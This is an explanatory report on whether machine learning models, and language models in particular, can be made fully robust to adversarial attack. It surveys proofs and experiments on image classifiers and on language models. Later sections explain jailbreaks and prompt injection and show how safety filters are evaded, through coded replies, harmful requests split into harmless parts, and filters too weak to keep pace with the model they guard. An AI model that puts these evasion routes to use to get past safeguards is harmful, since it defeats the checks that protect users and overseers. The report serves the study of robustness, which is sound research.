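# Can Language Models Be Made Fully Robust to Adversarial Attack?

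## What full robustness would mean

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to behave as intended even on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Early research focused on spam filters, malware detectors and programs that recognise objects in photographs. Much of the research has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and many users now let them read email, browse the web and run software, so an input that reliably makes a model misbehave can do more harm than a wrong answer on a screen. Whether anyone could build a language model with no such inputs depends a good deal on what counts as an input, what counts as a failure, and how strictly one takes "no".

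### Two examples, and how researchers found the problem

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a label they had chosen. The changes were hard to see, but AlexNet labelled the altered pictures as ostriches, whatever they showed. The paper called such inputs "adversarial examples".

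Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to a standard set of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on an entirely separate set of images.

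A language model can fail in a similar way. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which DeepSeek V3 was asked for the chance of at least ten heads in twelve flips of a fair coin, given that the first two were heads. It correctly answered 7/128, but when the question ended with the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, it answered 7/32. An automated search found additions of this kind that made the model answer wrongly on 574 (35%) of the 1,618 problems it had first solved. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, was much more robust. With three selected additions to choose from, the attackers raised its error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the cat fact alone did not raise it.

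Recent models often cope well with irrelevant text that wasn't chosen to cause errors. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the models tested still reasoned correctly with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt, and several made no mistakes with 128. But *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, recorded a 26% drop for Qwen3-32B with only 20 such rules. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy fell as the distracting text became more similar to the question. All of these benchmarks measure performance on ordinary clutter, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. The handwritten digits show how much performance can differ between the two.

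Security researchers had found the problem in malware detectors a few months before the ostrich examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in September 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that judge a PDF file by counting certain keywords in it. An attacker cannot easily delete anything from a malicious file without breaking it, but can add harmless keywords. Adding five to ten got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier, the simplest kind. Earlier studies had attacked only linear and similarly simple classifiers, but this method also worked on neural networks.

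In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph, using a shift the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

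### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. It need not be a small change to an original picture, and there need not be an original at all. Language models can also fail because a question is simply hard, so this report adds a condition: an adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err where a competent human judge would not.

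A claim of robustness then needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Biggio and colleagues described their attacker in these terms, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

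Researchers classify an attacker's knowledge of a model as white-box, meaning the attacker can see all its parameters, or black-box, meaning the attacker sees only its outputs. Keeping the parameters secret offers limited protection. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, attacked the substitute, and found that the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as files built with full knowledge of it. For language models, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) similarly reported attacks, developed with white-box access to some models, that also worked on others whose parameters the attackers could not see.

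Attackers vary even more in what they are free to do. On the scale that Gilmer and colleagues set out, the most constrained attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that nobody could notice. Further along, a pirate streaming a boxing match may crop the video or film it off a television screen to get it past a copyright filter, as long as the fight remains watchable. At the far end, an unrestricted adversary may submit any input. A restricted adversary must keep to a stated limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel or a maximum number of added tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). In the contest that *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed for image classifiers, attackers could use any picture whose correct label was beyond dispute.

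Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats jailbreaks as a separate problem from small perturbations, with its own attacks and defences. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes a harmless version, in which the prompt contains a marked passage that the model has been told to ignore, followed by a maths problem. The attacker writes the passage and succeeds if the model answers 42 instead of solving the problem.

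### Robustness as a formula

For a restricted adversary, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's task into one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(x+\delta,\; y;\; \theta)\,\Bigr]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input, say a photograph, is *x*, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from *S*, the set of changes the threat model allows. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one input. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over examples from *D*, the distribution of inputs the model has to handle. The minimum over θ means that the developer chooses parameters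 that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. If that loss falls to almost zero, the model is perfectly robust to every attack in *S*.

In image research, *S* usually contains all changes that move no pixel value by more than a perturbation limit, ε. A common limit for small pictures is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when each input is attacked within the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compare the two on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. The best clean accuracy was about 100%, and their best robust accuracy was 74%, a record at the time.

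For a large network, researchers approximate the inner maximum, commonly with projected gradient descent, a search that improves an attack in small steps while keeping it inside the limit. A better search may find failures that this one missed, so robust accuracy measured by attack can only be too high. The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden behaviour. For the same reason, it can only understate what a stronger attacker would achieve.

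### From pixels to prompts

The pixel limit makes mistakes easy to count. Everyone agrees what the original picture shows, and a change of eight steps should not alter that, so a program can count any different label as a mistake without human judgment. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes this setup as a "toy game", useful for its clarity, and recommends making ε as large as possible while the correct label stays the same. Even within the limit, though, an attack sometimes changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and concluded that roughly 10% of all attacked pictures no longer fitted their original labels. If an attacked picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse, a model that labels it as something else is not clearly wrong.

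With a chatbot, neither *S* nor *L* has a natural definition. A user can type anything, so *S* contains every text the model can accept. *L* would have to measure harm, and reasonable people disagree about what is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues list the consequences in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but the judge also makes mistakes, and an attack can fool it too. Many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is useless. It is also unclear which prompts should count as attacks. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but tells the user nothing new.

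Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because the defender only has to prevent one kind of behaviour, while a classifier must find the right label every time. That seems fair where a program can recognise the forbidden behaviour. The argument is much weaker for a rule like "do not assist anyone in causing harm", because the same answer may be fine for one person and dangerous for another.

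A few language tasks fall in between, because the attacker can write any prompt but the answers can be checked. In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) let an attacker insert any text before the end of a sum such as 2 + 2. They easily found text that made every model they tried, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, get such sums wrong. Steering a model to a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any error. Training against these attacks helped a good deal but did not remove the weakness. Far better models exist now, but the experiment shows that vague definitions of harm are not the whole difficulty, since nobody disputes the answer to 2 + 2. Arithmetic still requires some judgement, because altering a problem can change its meaning. When Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the altered problems that DeepSeek R1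 had got wrong, only 60% still had their original meaning.

### Three meanings of "full"

In the strongest sense, a model is fully robust if no input makes it fail. For a language model facing an unrestricted adversary, "no input" covers every text that anyone could submit. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but testing can never establish it because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Establishing full robustness would therefore require a proof, which in turn requires an exact definition of failure.

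A more modest claim, expressed by the min-max formula, is that no failing input exists within a stated limit. For some models and inputs, researchers can prove that no attack within the limit can change the output, a guarantee called certified robustness. The guarantee applies only within that limit, so if it covers ten added keywords in a PDF file, an attacker who adds eleven may still change the output.

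"Fully robust" can also mean that failing inputs exist but nobody can find one with a realistic amount of computation. Cryptography works on this basis. An attacker could in principle guess the key to an encrypted message, but the search would take far too long. Mądry and colleagues make this comparison, but concede that researchers do not yet understand well how computationally hard many machine learning problems are. A claim of this sort can therefore stop being true when somebody invents a better search. Biggio and colleagues saw this on a small scale in 2013. Neural networks seemed much more robust to their basic attack than other malware detectors did, but only because the search stalled when it had no signal about which direction to take. The attack succeeded once they also steered the search towards files that resembled harmless ones.

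Evidence for or against one of these claims may not affect the others. A proof that every model of some type has failing inputs rules out a model of that type with none, but attackers might still be unable to find those inputs. When skilled people attack a model and fail, that supports the claim that failing inputs are hard to find. The support depends on the quality of the attempt and is strongest when they designed the attack around the particular defence. If people repeatedly and easily break a model in public use, the evidence is harder to dismiss, because it shows both that failing inputs exist and that people can find them.

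A model that refuses every request trivially meets all three standards. Rando and colleagues call such a model "safe-but-useless". In image research, robust accuracy guards against this kind of solution because it counts wrong answers. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" gives the same answer under any attack, but if frogs are one of ten equally common kinds of picture, its robust accuracy is only 10%. Attack success rate has no such safeguard, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's performance on ordinary tasks and its rate of over-refusal, which is how often it refuses harmless requests.

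## Proofs about classifiers: when accuracy and robustness conflict

A robust classifier is useful only if it is also accurate, and several well-known proofs concern whether a classifier can be both. They use artificial data because a proof needs an exact description of how the data are generated, and nobody can write one for photographs, let alone for English. For some artificial distributions, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. For others, such a classifier exists, but finding it takes far more data or computation than finding one that is only accurate.

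### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of this conflict. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, and has a label of +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Suppose the rest are 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, because its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

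The average of the weak features predicts the label much better than the strong feature does. Averaging 10,000 independent numbers reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is always 1 or −1.

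Shifting each of 10,000 features by 0.06, which is small compared with a feature of size 1, moves the input a straight-line distance of 6. This is exactly the distance between the centres of the two classes, measured on the weak features alone.

No cleverer way of combining the features avoids the problem. Let *p* be the probability that the strong feature matches the label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

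$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs, and there the weak features disagree with it. A classifier with only 1% clean error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so it creates the same disagreement in the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the clean ones whose features disagree, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, the strong and weak features all indicate the wrong label. Getting some of those right would reduce clean accuracy by more than it increased robustness.

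The limit on accuracy under attack rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness in this example lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points. More data cannot reduce this drop, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. There would be no drop if the strong feature were always right.

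Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a simple real task, telling handwritten fives from sevens with a linear classifier. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs built to make it fail, gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. Larger robust image models usually lose clean accuracy too. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found average losses of 4 to 14 points compared with ordinary models of the same design. An unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness could explain these losses, but so could a shortage of data or poor training methods.

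### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an accurate one. The two classes are round clouds of points in *d* dimensions, with moderate noise. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% clean error. But if an attacker may shift each coordinate by a small fixed amount, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √*d*. With fewer, its expected robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

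The single example points in roughly the right direction, but each of its coordinates contains a random error. When the classifier adds up the coordinates of a new input, these errors mostly cancel. An attacker can shift each coordinate slightly so that the errors add up instead. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of tiny shifts for linear models. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors until the attacker can no longer exploit them.

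With enough examples, a classifier for this distribution can be both accurate and robust, which is impossible in the example with 10,000 weak features. The extra data needed isn't hopelessly large either. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so robustness would take about √3072, or 55, times as many examples, though the theorem leaves constant factors open.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white picture. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any small shift, and a classifier that does this needs no more data than an ordinary one. That may be why researchers had much more success with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white,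 than with colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, much of the robustness an adversarially trained network learned on its training pictures did not carry over to new ones. It correctly labelled 47% of attacked test pictures, about 50 percentage points below its result on attacked training pictures.

### Errors close to every input

Another argument starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks in 500 dimensions to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 around the same centre. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers still found errors on the inner sphere by searching, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points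 on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) proves that a model with even a small error rate at telling two concentric high-dimensional spheres apart must have errors near most points. In high dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Suppose a model mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, which has radius 1. The errors are furthest from the other points on average if they form a single cap around a pole, but in 500 dimensions even that cap reaches nearly to the equator, and the average distance to an error is about 0.1. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises this distance only to about 0.23.

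The theorem applies only to models that make some errors. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a classifier that measures the length of the input makes none. Such a classifier withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also checked how well their argument applies to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.6. An ordinary network that mislabelled 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network's errors could have been much further away without being rarer, so high-dimensional geometry does not explain why they were so close.

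Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general theorem. They treated a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. For a random picture from that class, the classifier either gives the wrong label already or gives one somewhere within a straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least

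$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here *U* is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly. With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99.9%. A change of length 1 is small in a 3,072-dimensional cube, whose diagonal is about 55.

Real pictures are far from evenly spread, since a random setting of the pixels almost always looks like static. If the pictures in a class kept each of their 3,072 values within one half of its range, *U* would be at least 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. At the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, it guarantees nothing even when *U* is 1, although a tighter version can help when a class takes up very little of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the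 data, not the number of dimensions.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has thought of the right algorithm yet. They doubted that data was the obstacle because they proved that, under fairly general assumptions, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. Their main theorem shows that computation can be the obstacle.

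The proof uses a task with an easy clue and a hidden one. A simple linear classifier quickly learns the easy clue, but a small change to the input can erase it. The hidden clue lies in a few randomly chosen directions among a great many. The two classes are far apart along those directions, so a classifier that used them would withstand large changes. But both classes share so many statistical averages with random noise that the directions are extremely hard to detect. An algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as the usual methods for training neural networks do, would need a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), proved that such a task can be hard under a standard assumption from cryptography.

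Nobody has shown that the classes of photographs or sentences are hidden in this way. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that the robust clues in photographs are not so well hidden. Still, the theorem means that even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it.

A model may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke considered models that fit their training data closely enough to fit random noise in the labels. With *n* examples of *d* numbers each, a model can do this with about *n* parameters. They proved that a smooth fit, in which the output changes only slowly with the input, needs about *n* × *d* parameters. A model with *p* parameters must somewhere have a slope of at least roughly √(*nd*/*p*). For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, *n* × *d* is about 150 million.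 The law assumes that the inputs spread out in all directions, much like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the true requirement may be lower. A very large model can still have steep slopes, so size alone does not guarantee robustness.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, disputed that the conflict is inherent in image classification. For each image in four standard datasets, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.22, about seven times the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031) on an attacker's change to any pixel. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, the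 smallest distance between training images with different labels was three times the limit, after they excluded three faulty examples.

If all possible pictures of different classes lie more than twice the limit apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfect. An attacked picture stays within the limit of its own class and further than that from every other, so its label never changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. To support this, they tested dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, dropout raised clean accuracy on the house numbers from 92% to 94% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%.

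The distance measurements by Yang and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs from that distribution, even the closest two with opposite labels would differ by more than 4 in some feature, roughly seventy times the attacker's limit of 0.06. This is because any two inputs with 10,000 randomly varying features are bound to differ a lot in at least one of them. Yet no classifier that labels 99% of new inputs from that distribution correctly can have a robust accuracy above 19%. Labelling by the nearest class requires knowing where the whole class lies, and a finite sample in thousands of dimensions does not show that. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their result covers only the collections they measured, unless one assumes those collections represent all the pictures that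 could occur.

The same caution applies to calculations of the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve, which *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reviews. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier such calculations gave a minimum of zero for standard image datasets at the usual limits, but they too used finite samples.

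A better reason to think an image classifier can be both accurate and robust is that people seem to be both. Anticipating this argument, Tsipras and colleagues noted that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a model as robust as a person might have to give up the accuracy it gains from those features, though this loss would be modest for most purposes.

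### Whether the definition is at fault

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blamed the conflict on how researchers define robustness. The usual definition requires a model to keep the original label for every altered input within the limit, even when the alteration changes the correct label. They proposed comparing the model's answer for each altered input with the correct answer for that altered input. A model that always gives the true probability of each label is then both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

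Their point applies well to the example with 10,000 weak features. After the attack, the weak features look just like those of the opposite class, and even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would usually choose the wrong label. If an adversarial example has to be an input that a competent judge would label correctly, the attack produces hardly any. Photographs are different, because an altered picture of a dog usually still looks like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model fell 26 percentage points short of perfect robust accuracy, and by their estimates, changing the definition would remove at most about 10 of those points.

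Robey relaxes the definition in another way, by requiring the right answer for nearly all changes within the limit instead of all of them. In some problems this removes much of the loss in clean accuracy. This definition makes sense for random disturbances such as bad weather or a dirty lens, but an attacker will look for the few changes that still produce a wrong answer.

### From artificial distributions to real data

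Recent proofs cover much broader families of distributions, and some show a milder conflict. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) assumes that the probability of each label varies smoothly across inputs. Sometimes the correct label changes in a narrow strip and then changes back. A classifier can ignore the strip and get the inputs inside it wrong, or follow it and leave inputs near its edges open to attack. Zhang and colleagues calculated, up to constant factors, how much robust error a classifier can avoid by accepting more clean error.

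In one of their examples, a classifier that learns as fast as possible from clean data has a robust error that is larger than necessary by a factor that grows as *n*^(1/24), where *n* is the number of training examples. For a million examples, this factor is only about 1.8. The example is a mild case, with a single input dimension and an attacker whose limit shrinks as the data grow. Against an attacker with a fixed limit, some trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains in the worst case, even when the distribution is known exactly.

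Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, asked how far the boundary between two classes has to move to make a classifier as robust as possible. If the classifier can draw a boundary of any shape, the boundary has to move at most a constant times ε where the ideal boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε where it has corners. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers classifiers of every kind, although Morris, Murray and Stinson present it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because even a small move of the boundary changes many labels if many inputs lie close to it. The guarantee for finite data requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5*d*) examples, a number with thousands of digits for CIFAR-10 images and an ε of 0.03.

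Most language models are built on transformers, a type of neural network. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified linear transformer, adversarial training can leave more error on clean inputs than necessary, even with unlimited data.

A single artificial distribution can refute a general claim, such as the claim that more data and better algorithms will always make a classifier both accurate and robust. It cannot show that accuracy and robustness conflict on photographs, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, says only that the trade-off occurs on some distributions. To apply the 19% limit to photographs, someone would have to show that robust features leave a fair number of pictures ambiguous and that only fragile features can settle those cases.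 If the robust features were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could rely on them alone and lose almost no accuracy.

These proofs apply even less directly to chatbots. They assume a fixed set of labels and an attacker who can move an input only a short distance. Neither assumption fits a chatbot whose users can type anything, so proofs about prompts need different assumptions.

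## Proofs about language models: limits on alignment and filtering

A developer can try to prevent harmful replies by training the model to refuse, or by adding a safeguard classifier, a separate model that filters prompts or replies. Researchers have proved limits on both methods. The proofs cover attackers who can write any prompt, but each depends on an assumption about the model, the filter or the harm. Some of these assumptions fit real systems much better than others.

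### A model as a mixture of behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. This is a natural picture of a model that learned from both polite and abusive writers. Safety training leaves the ill-behaved source with only a small weight, α. A prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

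$$\frac{\text{new weight of the ill-behaved source}}{\text{new weight of the well-behaved source}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(\text{prompt})}{P_+(\text{prompt})}$$

Here *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved sources would write the prompt. Suppose α is one in a million, and the ill-behaved source is ten times as likely as the well-behaved one to write each sentence of the prompt. Each sentence then multiplies the ill-behaved source's odds by ten. Its weight is 0.1% after three sentences, about 50% after six, and 99% after eight, when the model continues the prompt almost exactly as the ill-behaved source would. If better training made α ten thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only four more sentences.

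The theorem makes this precise. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each of its sentences multiplies the odds in its favour by at least *e*^β, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Some prompt then brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

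$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

In this formula, ε is a small margin, not a perturbation limit. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, the formula gives nine sentences.

Some common safeguards only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer generates *n* replies and sends the best one, the attacker needs (ln *n*)/β more sentences, which in the example means three more for a thousand replies. A fixed opening instruction to behave well adds length in proportion to its own. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

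To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023, to be disagreeable, and used the copy's sentences as a prompt for the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, as their fitted values had predicted. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the original, which had safety training, than for a version without it. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. The experiment is weak evidence about dangerous requests, because disagreeableness is a mild failing and the trained copy is only a stand-in for the ill-behaved source.

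The proof by Wolf and colleagues requires more than a nonzero probability of the bad behaviour, although their summary of the result mentions only that condition. If a model wrote a harmful sentence one time in a million whatever the prompt, harm would have a nonzero probability but no prompt could increase it. The mixture assumption excludes this model because it requires a source that stays bad however long the text becomes. It also requires the user's sentences to count as evidence about what the model will write next. This is reasonable for a model that continues documents, where abuse often follows abuse. But a chat model can learn to separate the user's words from its own, and the more it does so, the less an abusive prompt raises the chance of an abusive reply.

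*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves a different kind of limit, using analytic functions. These are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere on a connected domain. If the ideal responses to harmful inputs and to benign inputs follow two different analytic functions, no single setting of the model's parameters can match both exactly. This result has little bearing on practical safety, because a smooth function can come very close to two different targets on two separate regions, and a refusal doesn't have to match the ideal exactly.

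### What a filter can decide

A perfect filter would make the model's own weaknesses matter much less. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that no filter can always judge the meaning of a text correctly. Their clearest case is a model that writes computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

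For example, suppose a program runs a calculation and then deletes all the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation ends. A filter that classified all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and passes every harmless one. A filter can still block every harmful program if it passes only those it can prove harmless, but it will also block many harmless programs that it cannot analyse. In an extreme version that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the developer approves every possible input and output in advance, so the model works much like a lookup table.

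Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. If a user can get the model to reply in a code that the filter cannot decode, any innocent-looking reply could stand for a harmful one. A filter that checks only the reply, and must block whatever could carry a harmful meaning, has to block everything or nothing. The result does not cover filters that also check the prompt. A filter can often block a coded reply because it is unreadable, but a filter without such a rule can miss many harmful replies. In *Position*, a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4-turbo gave unsafe replies in code and that other models did not identify them as harmful.

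Even a filter that judged each reply correctly would miss harm that a user assembles from harmless parts. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent. In the worst case, where nothing screens the questions, a patient user could extract any answer one bit at a time even if the filter allows only two different replies.

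How much an attacker gains this way depends on how much they must already know about which parts to request and how to combine them. An attacker who gets single letters of the alphabet from a model learns nothing, since arranging them into a harmful text requires knowing the text. Ready-made functions might save a competent programmer some work but would be of little use to a novice. A developer can look for suspicious combinations of requests across a user's conversations, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

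### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most safeguard classifiers are much smaller than the models they guard, because a large one would make every reply slower and more expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved that this difference in computing power can make filtering impossible. They assume that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but cannot be solved with less than a set amount of computation. They also require the filter to accept nearly all innocent prompts.

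Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a supply of prompts that make it produce harmful replies, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter fails because it lacks the time the model has to work out what the harmful prompts mean. The attacker needs no secret arrangement with the model's developer and can produce harmful prompts about as quickly as innocent ones.

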